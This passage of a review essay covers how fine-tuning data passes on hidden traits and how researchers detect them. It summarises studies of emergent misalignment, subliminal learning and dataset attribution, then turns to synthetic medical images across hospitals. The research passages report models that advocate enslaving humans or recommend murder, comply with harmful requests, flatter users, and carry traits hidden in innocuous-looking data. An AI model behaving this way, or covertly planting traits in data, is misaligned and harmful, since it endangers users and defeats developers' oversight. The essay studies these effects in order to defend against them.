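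For the other two clauses, training on documents about the charter raised GLM-4.5-Air's rate of following them from 19% to 53%, and the smaller Gemma 3 27B's rate from 26% to 37%. These gains shrank when the team replaced the documents that contained worked examples of the two clauses with descriptions. Both models would have scored nearly full marks on a test made up of cases like the fine-tuning data. Developers can detect the weakness only if they deliberately leave some rules out of the demonstrations and score each rule separately.

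Even a separate score can mislead if it measures success at the task instead of use of the rule. In another experiment, the team invented "Python 4", a programming language with odd rules, and demonstrated four of the rules but only described four others. After fine-tuning, the models solved more problems, including some whose reference solutions used the undemonstrated rules. When the researchers read the code, they found that nearly all of the solutions to those problems were workarounds, not the generalisation they had hoped for. For example, the models multiplied two matrices the long way instead of using the language's built-in operator. On problems written to require a single rule each, the models used the undemonstrated rules less after fine-tuning than before.

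## Training effects that careful reading does not reveal

In the charter experiment, a short program could have found the 164 bad assignments because each broke a written rule. Other training effects come from data that breaks no such rule. Readers may spot a fault in the data without predicting how far its effects will spread, or they may find nothing wrong with any example and the trained model may still misbehave.

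In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by claiming that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A security expert who reviewed the training data would have found the vulnerabilities in the code, but would probably have expected the training only to make the model write bad code.

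### A liking for owls, passed on in numbers

Subliminal learning happens when a student model picks up its teacher's trait from data that has no visible connection to the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, demonstrated it with lists of numbers:

1. They told a teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers.
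2. A program discarded every answer that was not a plain list of numbers. They kept 10,000 of the rest.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the student, on those lists.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 200 times each.

GPT-4.1 nano named the owl 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time after it. The researchers repeated the experiment with four other animals and five trees, and every student came to name its teacher's favourite more often. Numbers from teachers with a different favourite, or none stated, had no such effect. The effect was weaker when the researchers asked for stories or gave multiple-choice questions. It was much weaker when they shuffled the numbers, so the order of the numbers matters.

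Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. The team made a misaligned teacher by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure code, had it write lists of numbers, and removed any list that contained one of 34 numbers with dark associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining lists gave misaligned answers to neutral prompts, such as "hey I feel bored", almost 10% of the time. GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning never did, and the students of two control teachers did so less than 1% of the time.

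One of the control teachers was trained on the same insecure code as the misaligned teacher. Their training data differed only in the requests, which in the control's case asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The control teacher stayed aligned. An expert who graded only the code would have given both datasets the same mark.

Cloud and colleagues also tested more realistic data, worked solutions to school maths problems. They removed wrong answers and anything that an LLM judge found even slightly suspicious. The student trained on the misaligned teacher's remaining solutions still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, and some of these recommended murder. A developer who counted the rejected solutions could have noticed a problem, because the filter rejected 56% of the misaligned teacher's solutions and only 12% and 23% of the control teachers'.

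The researchers report in an earlier summary, *Subliminal Learning* (2025), that they read many examples from the filtered data and saw no sign of a trait. A language model asked to identify the trait from the data did no better than chance. Putting the whole dataset in a model's prompt, instead of training on it, did not change the model's favourite animal.

### Why the teacher and student must be related

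Cloud and colleagues found that students did not reliably pick up the teacher's preference from the numbers when the two were built on different base models. This suggests that the numbers do not themselves mean "owl", because if they did, any capable model should be able to learn the preference from them. The exception was that preferences transferred in both directions between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which, according to an OpenAI developer, share a starting point.

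A theorem in the same paper helps to explain this. Suppose that the teacher and student start with identical parameters, and that training moves the teacher a small distance ε in some direction Δ. The student then takes one training step to imitate the teacher's outputs on any inputs x. With squared error as the measure of imitation, the student's step s satisfies

s · Δ ≈ 2ε × average over x of |J(x)Δ|²

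where J(x) describes how the outputs for x respond to a small change in each parameter. The dot product on the left is positive when the student moves in broadly the same direction as the teacher. The right-hand side is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative, whatever the inputs are. If the teacher's training made it like owls, a student that imitates it on lists of numbers will also move a little towards liking owls. The exception is when the teacher's change has no effect at all on its outputs for those inputs.

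If the teacher and student start from different parameters, most of the student's training step comes from that difference, and the teacher's new trait has little effect on the step.

The theorem covers one very small training step in which the student is trained on the teacher's full numerical outputs. The experiments used many steps on sampled, filtered text, so the theorem helps explain the results but does not predict their size. A small experiment by Cloud and colleagues comes closer to the theorem's conditions. They gave an image classifier ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and 50 extra outputs with no meaning, and trained a teacher to recognise handwritten digits. They then trained a student with the same starting parameters to copy only the meaningless outputs, on images of random noise. The student could recognise real digits with high accuracy, although it had never trained on one.

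Developers can therefore reduce the risk by choosing a teacher from an unrelated family of models, if they know each model's history. Cloud and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations cover where models and data come from as well as how a model behaves. Developers can also test the teacher directly for unwanted traits, which is easier than looking for them in the numbers it generates.

### Paraphrases of insults to dolphins

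Most synthetic training data for language models is ordinary prose, not lists of numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested whether a teacher model can pass on a preference when it has no control over the meaning of the text. They told a teacher that had a strong preference for a certain animal to faithfully paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. An LLM judge rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed any that contained words connected with the animal.

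Students of the dolphin-loving teacher named dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher that had paraphrased the same sentences. The gain was 11 points for eagles and only 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves. The result for owls could have been due to chance.

The researchers then had the teachers paraphrase insults to their favourite animals, such as a sentence calling a dolphin's bloated appearance displeasing. The gains were about the same as before, at 18 points for dolphins and 13 for eagles. Anyone who screened this dataset for bias would have expected it to turn a model against dolphins, if it had any effect.

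Subtly softened insults could in principle explain the result. A second LLM judge rejected 1–2% of the paraphrases that the first had accepted. The researchers read the rejected ones and found seven softened or reversed insults to dolphins and two to eagles, which seems too few to matter. But no human independently checked the paraphrases, and both judges could have missed the same small shifts in tone.

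### How fragile the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning depends on a particular way of fine-tuning. LoRA is a low-cost method that leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here W₀ is a table of original weights, B and A are two narrow tables that training adjusts, and α sets the size of the change. The rank r is the width of the narrow tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536.

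In experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, the effect was weak at very low ranks and at high ranks, and strongest in between. It disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. The rank that produced the strongest effect also differed between animals, which may be why Cloud and colleagues, who used only rank 8 for their open models, found the effect for just a few animals.

The effect also depended on the instructions before the question. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers, up from 9%, when the test began with the same standard instructions as its training data. Without those instructions, the figure was 13%. A developer could therefore test a student without its usual instructions, find almost no sign of a trait, and release a model that shows the trait when those instructions are present.

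The paper's title claims more than its evidence supports. OpenAI does not reveal how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues could not examine the GPT models in which the effect is strongest and most consistent. Neither the theorem nor the digit classifier involved LoRA. LoRA may well be necessary for the effect in some language models, which would be good news for developers who fine-tune all the weights, but nobody has shown this in general.

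### Looking for an unknown trait

Developers can test for a liking for owls only if they suspect one. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, describe a method for finding a trait that nobody has named. A single teacher writes several datasets for different tasks, and the researchers fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each. They record how far each copy's weights moved, and then look for a direction in which all the copies moved by a similar amount:

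û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

Δ̄ is the average change in the weights, and S measures how much the changes vary between datasets. In a simple case with separate directions, the formula divides each direction's average by its variance. Suppose three copies move 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 units towards liking owls, and 2, 5 and 8 units towards being better at code. The average movement towards code is five times as large but varies far more. Dividing by the variance gives 150 for owls and 0.8 for code, so the liking for owls stands out.

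The researchers then exaggerate the change in that direction and read what the model writes. In their tests, the models began to mention the animal in answers about other subjects. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of performance on the tasks. People still judge the result, but because the trait is invisible in the training data, they read the exaggerated model's answers, where it is easy to see.

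The method always produces some direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so someone has to check what the direction does. It also assumes that the trait affects every dataset about equally and isn't needed for the tasks. So far, Egan and colleagues have tested it only on preferences for animals.

### Removing the examples that seem responsible

One way to try to correct an unwanted habit in a model is to find the training examples that taught it, remove them and train again. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee began by testing this on a dataset where they knew which examples were harmful. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. They used several methods to rank the examples by how much each seemed to contribute to misalignment, then removed the top 6,000 and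 retrained the model.

| How the team chose 6,000 examples to remove | Harmful examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| Estimated effect on the model's parameters | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Similarity of changes in internal activity | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Simple classifier of internal activity | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 0% |
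| Known source of each example | 6,000 | 0% |

The LLM judge was almost perfect, and misalignment fell to zero even though 163 harmful examples remained. About the same number of bad assignments had overturned the charter training. The results may differ because the other examples here showed a normal, well-behaved assistant, while the other assignments in the charter experiment were consistent with either motive.

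The team then applied these methods to ordinary data. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on about 25,000 examples from its public instruction data, and chose several habits that seemed to result from this training. These included using bold type, presenting both sides of an argument, leaning liberal and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the 10% or 25% of examples that a method ranked highest generally reduced these habits no more than removing the same number at random. For presenting both sides, the team also removed increasing amounts of data in the order of the LLM judge's ranking, and the habit declined no faster than with random removal.

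Refusal was the main exception. Removing the highest-ranked examples made the model refuse less. When the team added highly ranked examples to a set of coding problems, a model trained on the mixture refused more, which is good evidence that training on those examples causes refusals.

Rosser and Lee suspect that no particular examples taught the other habits, since models trained only on coding problems or only on reasoning problems developed many of them too. OLMo 3 had already seen a lot of assistant-style text in midtraining, so almost any fine-tuning may lead it to act like an assistant, with all the usual habits. To check, they took the model before fine-tuning and had it continue the start of an assistant's answer. It already showed most of the habits, and only refusing and validating feelings seemed to be new.

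This explanation is incomplete, because most of the habits also appeared when the team fine-tuned a version of OLMo 3 that had not been through midtraining. Training that version on a narrow kind of data, however, reproduced the habits less fully.

One reader of the post called its title mildly misleading, and the person who replied conceded that the work has no bearing on filtering pretraining data, where a filter could remove material before a model learned it. Another reader questioned one of the most surprising results, that deleting bold type from training examples did not reduce the model's use of it. This reader quickly tried to replicate the experiment with Claude's help and found that deleting bold type from the right examples, beyond the coding ones, did reduce it. In the replication, the model used bold in 69% of its answers before fine-tuning, whereas the team had reported 29%.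 The reader warned that the replication could be wrong in subtle ways, perhaps because it used different questions.

Participants also discussed whether a better expert could succeed where these filters fail. In a related study, a preference for Catholicism persisted after researchers removed every example that seemed to express it. One participant suspected that an expert on Catholicism would notice a slight lean in every document. Nobody has tested this. If so, an expert could detect some effects that look subliminal, though that could hardly apply to lists of numbers.

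### Predicting a trait before training

A different kind of test looks at how the training data affects activity inside the model that will learn from it. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes how to find the pattern of activations that goes with a trait such as flattery. Prompts lead the model to write some responses that show the trait and some that do not, and the persona vector v is the difference between the average activations a:

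v = average a(responses with the trait) − average a(responses without it)

To predict the effect of a training set, the researchers take each request xᵢ and compare the response in the data, yᵢ, with the response that the model would have written itself, ŷᵢ:

projection difference = (1/n) Σᵢ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ) − a(xᵢ, ŷᵢ)] · v/|v|

The result is large if the training responses lie further in the direction of the trait than the model's own responses do. This comparison matters because training on flattering responses will hardly change a model that already flatters just as much.

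Anthropic tested this on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with three traits: evil, flattery and making up facts. One training set contained wrong answers to maths problems, and models trained on it developed all three traits. A maths teacher could have identified every wrong answer without expecting that training on them would make a model evil. The projection difference, calculated before training, predicted well how strongly each dataset would produce each trait.

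The researchers also applied the method to LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with language models. Models trained on the conversations with the highest scores for a trait showed more of it than models trained on a random selection. This remained true after an LLM judge removed the conversations that openly displayed the trait. Some high-scoring examples did not look like problems to people either. For example, romantic role-play scored high for flattery, and answers to vague questions encouraged the model to make things up. The second connection makes sense in hindsight, because a model that answers a vague question has to guess what the user meant.

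In *Concept Influence* (2026), a filter based on such a vector also worked well. A model trained on only the safest 5% of a dataset matched the general ability of one trained on all of it and scored much lower for evil.

### Predicting changes that nobody has named

A persona vector covers one trait, which someone has to choose in advance. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, instead searched Dolci, a public preference dataset, for anything it might teach. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of narrower features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They grouped related features, and also sorted the response pairs into clusters by subject. For each cluster B and each group of features, they calculated

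Δ = average of u inside B − average of u outside B

where u is how much more often the features are active in the better response than in the worse one. The second term corrects for general differences between good and bad responses. Better responses tend to be longer, for instance, so they activate more features of every kind.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the pairs and measured which features became more or less common in its answers. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in these changes for features across the whole dataset (R² = 0.9), and 58% for changes limited to particular kinds of prompt (R² = 0.58). Many of those kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1% of the data, often too little to have a noticeable effect.

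The high R² of 0.9 came from a fairly easy test, because the prompts were taken from Dolci itself and the researchers used the same kind of features to make the predictions and to measure the results. Tests with separate benchmarks are more convincing. The method predicted that Dolci would weaken the model's safeguards, because in some pairs the preferred response complied with a harmful request. After training, the model complied with more harmful requests, as did three other models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

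Bhalla and colleagues could also reduce this effect during training. The most reliable way was to subtract a penalty from the reward r for each response:

r′ = r − λs

where s measures how strongly the response shows the unwanted concept and λ sets the size of the penalty. This made the models refuse more harmful requests and kept much of the improvement in their general ability.

### Tracing a behaviour back to its examples

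*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, works backward from a behaviour that has already appeared to the data that caused it. Goodfire's researchers noticed that after preference training, OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, when they came with an instruction about format, such as a word limit. Without that instruction, the model refused both before and after the training, so testing with a standard set of harmful requests could have missed the change.

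The researchers calculated one vector for the behaviour and one for each training pair:

b = average of [a(response after training) − a(response before training)]

dᵢ = a(better response in pair i) − a(worse response in pair i)

They then ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity of b and dᵢ, b · dᵢ / (|b||dᵢ|), which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and retraining reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, without lowering scores on tests of maths or instruction following. Swapping the "better" and "worse" labels on the highest-ranked pairs reduced it by 78%, although maths scores fell slightly. Twenty models had written the responses, and leaving out the data from the four worst reduced the behaviour by 84%.

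An LLM judge and a method based on the model's parameters did better than the activation method when the researchers removed only a few pairs, but worse when they removed 30,000. Once the behaviour vector was ready, ranking the whole dataset with the activation method cost about $30, compared with $500 for the LLM judge and $320 for the parameter-based method.

Unlike the owl-loving teacher's numbers, the pairs at the top of this ranking had a fault that any careful reader would have noticed. The response marked as better complied with a crude or harmful request, and the one marked as worse refused. But at a minute per pair, reading the whole dataset would take one person about three years of full-time work, so the ranking was useful for choosing which pairs to read first.

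Rosser and Lee tried a version of the same activation method and found that it rarely beat removing examples at random. However, refusal was the main habit they could change by removing examples, and Goodfire also studied whether a model refuses harmful requests, so the two sets of results may be compatible. The method appears to work when particular examples teach a behaviour, but there is little evidence that it works when a habit comes from the model's earlier training.

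### Flattery about nonsense physics

Downstream tests can miss hidden effects as easily as readers do. Bhalla and colleagues gave their Dolci-trained model several standard tests of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. The scores hardly changed with preference training, so a developer would have concluded that the data was safe in this respect. Yet the search of the dataset had found a small cluster of pairs in which the preferred response flattered users who asked about physics. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that the trained model praised people for profound-sounding or nonsensical physics questions, which the model had answered neutrally before preference training.

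An average can hide this effect. Suppose nonsensical physics questions make up 0.1% of a test, and training raises the rate of flattery on them from 10% to 60% but leaves it at 10% on all other questions. The overall rate rises from 10% to 10.05%. A developer would need more than five million answers from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. If the test contained only nonsensical physics questions, fewer than 20 answers from each version would be enough.

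A developer has to know about the problem before writing such a test. Ai2, which develops the OLMo models and published the data, illustrates this with another example. Preference training also made the model more willing to write a type of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Researchers knew to test for compliance with harmful requests, but few would have thought to test for this.

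The flattery was hard to remove even after it had been found. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent four behaviours that appeared only on particular prompts, including the flattery and inventing web links on sensitive subjects. All four became less common on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. The researchers think that the model's flattery about physics is linked to its flattery in general, of which Dolci contains few clear examples. A stronger penalty on sycophancy only returned the general sycophancy scores to roughly their level before preference training, and a very strong penalty made the model worse at other tasks.

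## Whether gains hold at new hospitals and in new populations

Most of a successful diagnostic model's patients will be outside the hospital that supplied its training data. If developers test the model only at that hospital, they can miss serious faults, just as standard tests missed the flattery about physics.

### What changes between hospitals

Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, break the process that produces medical images into three parts:

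p(x, a, y) = p(y) · p(a | y) · p(x | a, y)

Here y is the disease, a is the patient's characteristics, such as age and sex, and x is the image. Each part can change at a new hospital:

- How common the disease is, p(y). Take the collapsed-lung model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Where 10% of patients have a collapsed lung, 47% of its alarms are right. Where 1% do, sensitivity and specificity can stay the same, but only about 7% of its alarms are right.
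- Who has the disease, p(a | y). The patients may be older, or have darker skin, than those the model learned from.
- What the disease looks like in a given patient, p(x | a, y). Scanners differ, and so do the dyes that laboratories use to stain tissue.

Held-out cases from the same hospital share all three parts with the training data, so a gain on them is weak evidence about any of these changes. Claude's honeypot training had the same weakness, since it worked on honeypots but much less well elsewhere. Synthetic data can make the problem worse, because a generator trained at one hospital also learns that hospital's scanner and mix of patients. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* warns that synthetic data may amplify these local patterns while seeming to add variety.

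*FunduSegmenter*, a study of retinal photographs, uses three test designs. In the internal design, the training and test images come from the same dataset. In the external design, the researchers train the model on one dataset and test it on each of the others. In the third, they train it on three datasets and test it on the fourth, leaving out a different dataset each time. If the training data is synthetic, the generator must not have been trained on data from the test hospital either.

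### Tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin photographs

Ktena and colleagues trained diffusion models in three fields of medicine. They conditioned each model on the diagnosis and, in two fields, also on the hospital or the patient's group. They kept each disease as common as in the real data but generated equal numbers of images for each hospital or group. The gains in the table are relative to a model trained without augmentation.

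| | Tissue slides | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labelled training data | Three hospitals | CheXpert, a US collection | Hawaii and California |
| Outside test | A hospital with different staining | ChestX-ray14, another US collection | Australia |
| Generator steered by | Diagnosis and hospital | Diagnosis | Diagnosis and sex |
| Synthetic share of training images | 50% | 100% | 75% |
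| Generator saw images from the outside site | No | No | Yes, without labels |
| Gain on the outside test | Accuracy up 48.5% | AUC up 5.2% | Sensitivity to skin cancers up 63.5% |

Most of the gain on tissue slides came from random changes of colour, which are much easier to produce than synthetic images. The best model used both, and was only 3.2% more accurate than a model that used the colour changes alone. Combined with the total gain, this implies that colour changes alone raised accuracy by about 44%. The synthetic images helped more when labelled slides were scarce. With only 100 labelled slides from each of two training hospitals, they raised accuracy and narrowed the gap between the hospitals where the model performed best and worst.

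The chest X-ray result is the cleanest test of a generator because the one used never saw an image from the outside collection. The gain was larger outside than inside. The AUC gap between men and women also shrank by 44.6% outside, or 0.031, which implies a fall from about 0.07 to 0.04. The benefit varied by condition. AUC for enlarged hearts rose by 21.1%, but synthetic images barely helped outside for atelectasis, in which part of a lung has lost its air. The gap between racial groups fell by 31.7% inside, but the outside collection has no race labels, so nobody knows whether that improvement carried over.

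The skin photographs combined all three kinds of change. In a 2023 preprint of the study, Ktena and colleagues show that basal cell and squamous cell carcinoma were the two most common conditions in the Australian data, while the US data had few examples of either. They also made the task harder by leaving at most 100 images of men in the training set. Synthetic images, half of them of men, then raised sensitivity to skin cancers by 27.3% on US patients and 63.5% on Australian patients. The gap between the sexes in Australia became 7.5 times smaller.

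These are relative figures, so a rise of 63.5% could take sensitivity from 30% to 49%, which would still miss about half of the cancers. The generator had also trained on unlabelled Australian photographs, so the result is useful to a developer who has unlabelled images from the place where the model will be used. It is weaker evidence of how a model would perform at a hospital that has not yet been chosen.

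Three dermatologists judged only half of the synthetic skin images good enough for a diagnosis. Their first diagnosis for those images was right 56% of the time, compared with 54% for other dermatologists on real photographs. Ktena and colleagues suspect that the synthetic images helped because they were unusually typical of each disease. Typical examples are rare in real data. Experts had confidently agreed on melanoma in just five of more than 15,000 training images. A model that has learned what melanoma typically looks like may depend less on how often melanoma occurred in the training data. This is a hypothesis, and the researchers did not compare typical synthetic images with less typical ones.

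### A gain that the home hospital did not show

In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) introduced RoentGen-v2, a successor to the chest X-ray generator RoentGen. They trained it on about 68,000 X-rays from one Boston hospital and used it to generate 565,154 synthetic ones. For each real report, they prompted it for every combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups, so these groups were much more evenly represented in the synthetic data than in the real data.

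They then trained several disease classifiers. One was trained on 66,000 real X-rays from the same hospital, another on a mix of those and the synthetic X-rays, and a third on the synthetic X-rays first and then the real ones. The table gives the average AUC across diseases.

| Test data | Real only | Mixed | Synthetic, then real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Boston hospital | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
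| CheXpert (US) | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| ChestX-ray14 (US) | 0.661 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| PadChest (Spain) | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| VinDr (Vietnam) | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

Adding half a million synthetic X-rays to the real training data improved the classifier on three of the four outside collections, but a developer who tested it only in Boston would have concluded that the synthetic images were useless. A classifier trained on synthetic X-rays alone scored 0.756 in Boston, worse than the one trained only on real X-rays, but did better than it on CheXpert (0.715) and PadChest (0.753).

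RoentGen-v2 was trained only on Boston patients, so its images can't have given the classifiers any information about scanners in Spain. The more even mix of patients may have helped, or the number of images may have made the classifiers less dependent on peculiarities of the Boston data. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but it does show that the order of training matters, because the last two columns of the table come from the same images. Despite the gains, even the best classifier was less accurate on every outside collection than in Boston.

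The results for fairness depend on the measure. In PadChest, Moroianu and colleagues compared groups of patients by age and sex. Training on synthetic and then real X-rays widened the gap in AUC between the best- and worst-served groups from 0.295 to 0.315, a change that could be chance. It narrowed the gap in underdiagnosis, the rate at which the model calls sick people healthy, from 0.603 to 0.490. In Boston, the AUC gap between groups defined by sex and race did not change, despite the balanced synthetic patients. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found that when models were made fairer by removing their reliance on demographic clues, the fairness did not transfer to new settings, which is another reason to measure fairness again at each site.

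Some studies appear to test a model on data from new hospitals but use collections that also supplied its training data. Rehman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, report that adding synthetic images raised one classifier's AUC on ChestX-ray14 from 0.792 to 0.858. But ChestX-ray14 and the other two real collections in the test had also supplied training data. The same classifier's largest gain, from 0.783 to 0.902, was on synthetic test images, and better performance on those does not itself benefit patients.

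### Throat images from Athens and Genoa

In *Clinically-guided Data Synthesis for Laryngeal Lesion Detection*, Baldini, Kushibar and colleagues (2025) had only 909 images of the larynx, all from a hospital in Athens, and used 727 of them for training. They trained a diffusion model on these, with the lesion's type, lighting and position as inputs, and rotated and resized the lesion areas to create new layouts. They then trained a program to draw boxes around lesions, adding synthetic images equal in number to 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% or 80% of the real ones.

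Performance was best at 10% on held-out images from Athens and on 88 images from a hospital in Genoa that had supplied no training data. The researchers therefore repeated the 10% condition with three different random selections of synthetic images. They also tried selecting the synthetic images on which the three resulting models disagreed most. The table reports average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the program misses lesions or raises false alarms.

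| Training images | Average precision, Athens | Average precision, Genoa | Lesions found, Genoa | Alarms that were right, Genoa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.80 | 0.36 | 38% | 50% |
| With 10% synthetic, chosen at random | 0.88 | 0.52 | 49% | 64% |
| With 10% synthetic, chosen by disagreement | 0.89 | 0.58 | 46% | 80% |

The gain in Genoa was twice the gain in Athens. Choosing the ratio by test score inflates a gain, as the earlier calculation showed. But the three random selections all scored between 0.51 and 0.53 in Genoa, so luck in choosing the images is unlikely to explain the rise from 0.36. That baseline is less certain, because it comes from a single training run and Genoa supplied few images. Selecting images by disagreement reduced false alarms but did not help the program find more lesions, and the program still missed over half of the lesions in Genoa.

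Five throat specialists looked at ten real and ten synthetic images and rated how strongly they agreed that each was real. Their average AUC was 0.507, almost exactly chance. The paper also reports an accuracy of 67%, which seems inconsistent with that AUC. The accuracy figure may count only the real images, in which case specialists who called most images real would score well. The specialists' ratings would have been the same whether the developers planned to add 10% or 80% synthetic data, so the developers could not have used them to find where the benefit would peak.

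### When a model learns to recognise the generator

Generators leave faint regular patterns in their images, and a model can learn to detect these instead of the disease. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 X-rays of healthy patients and 50 of patients with a rare disease, and its developers generate 950 more X-rays of the disease to balance the classes. Nearly all the diseased images are now synthetic, and none of the healthy ones are.

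A model that labels an image "diseased" only when it detects the generator's traces classifies all 950 synthetic images and all 1,000 healthy ones correctly, so its training accuracy is 1,950 out of 2,000, or 97.5%. It misses every real patient with the disease, but they make up just 2.5% of the images, so training does little to make the model learn anything else.

If the developers hold out a test set after mixing in the synthetic images, the model will score about 97.5% on that set too. On real patients from the same hospital, its accuracy would be 95%, and the developers would see the problem only if they checked its sensitivity, which would be 0%.

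A classifier trained to tell real chest X-rays from synthetic ones can mistake real images from an unfamiliar hospital for synthetic ones. Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026), in *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, trained a simple classifier for this task. It caught 4,677 of 5,000 synthetic X-rays from a generator that wasn't used in its training. But it also wrongly flagged 59% of real X-rays from a different collection in Indiana, compared with 5% of those from the collection it was trained on.

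The table shows how a disease model that relied on the same traces would perform on groups of real patients, each with 50 people who have the disease and 1,000 who don't. To keep the example simple, the model raises no false alarms at the familiar hospital.

| Images | Diseased cases flagged | Healthy cases flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set, including synthetic images | 950 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 | 97.5% |
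| Real patients, same hospital | 0 of 50 | 0 of 1,000 | 95% |
| Real patients, new hospital | 30 of 50 | 594 of 1,000 | 42% |

Sensitivity alone would now be misleading, because finding 30 of 50 patients looks like progress. The model also flags 60% of healthy people, so a flag doesn't help distinguish them from patients, and the AUC would be about 0.5. External testing reveals the shortcut if the developers report either sensitivity and specificity together or the AUC.

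Real models are likely to use both traces left by the image generator and genuine signs of disease. Such a model would detect disease in some patients at its original hospital, and could be mistaken for a mediocre model that relies only on genuine signs. *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) points out that the risk of learning such traces grows with the share of synthetic images.

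### Generating both classes

The obvious remedy is to generate 950 healthy X-rays as well, so that the traces appear equally often in both classes of synthetic image. A model that relies on traces alone would then classify 1,950 of the 2,950 images (66%) correctly, and would have to learn what the disease looks like to do better.

Some of the shortcut remains. Half of the synthetic patients have the disease but only 5% of the real ones do, so a model can still treat a real-looking image as evidence that the patient is healthy. To remove that clue, the disease would have to be equally common in both groups, which would take 19,000 healthy synthetic images for the 950 diseased ones. The disease would then be as rare in the training set as it was before the synthetic images were added.

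In *From Fake to Real*, Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) prove a more general version of this for datasets in which one group is over-represented in a class. Suppose most men in a collection of photographs are smiling and most women are not. Developers can add synthetic smiling women until the totals balance, but no amount of synthetic data removes the imbalance within the real photographs, so a model can learn that synthetic women smile and real women don't.

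Qraitem and colleagues train the model first on a balanced set of synthetic images, then on real images only, so it gains nothing in either stage by telling real from synthetic. Across three sets of photographs, this raised accuracy for the worst-served group by up to 20% over earlier ways of adding synthetic data. The second stage can bring back the bias in the real images, so the researchers combine this stage with other corrections.

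Moroianu and colleagues also found that training on synthetic images first and real images last worked best for chest X-rays. Traces of the generator are probably not the main reason, because the researchers kept each disease about as common in the synthetic X-rays as in the real ones. Training on real images last may instead help a model adjust to the kind of images it will be used on.

### What experts know about the next hospital

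Experts can tell developers what will be different at a new site before anyone has data from it. A pathologist knows that laboratories stain tissue differently, and random colour changes based on that knowledge produced most of the improvement in the tissue slide experiment. A dermatologist could have warned that an Australian clinic would see far more skin cancer than the US training data suggested. Developers can use a list of these differences to steer a generator, to decide what to vary in domain randomisation, or to choose test hospitals that differ in relevant ways. The list depends on what experts have seen elsewhere, so they could not produce it by looking at synthetic images from the first hospital.

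Expert readers are little help in detecting the traces that generators leave in images. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two neuroradiologists correctly classified about 49% and 52% of brain scans as real or synthetic, and they called about 80% of the synthetic scans real. A simple classifier that Shahriyar and colleagues trained to tell real from synthetic chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.987, even with the images shrunk to 256 pixels. In *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images*, gastroenterologists easily recognised images from an older type of generator but struggled with those from diffusion models, where their judgement would be needed most.

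A training set can therefore pass careful expert review and still make a shortcut easy to learn. *AI-powered hierarchical classification of ampullary neoplasms* describes a model that classifies growths where the bile duct meets the intestine. The researchers had 117 real images of one rare class and 166 of another. For each class, three experts reviewed 2,000 synthetic images and kept 1,000, so at least 85% of the training images in both classes were synthetic. The other classes had no synthetic images, so the model could have recognised the two rare classes by traces left by the image generator. The paper reports better classification, and nothing in it shows that the model did this, but the experts' check that the growths looked plausible could not have ruled it out.

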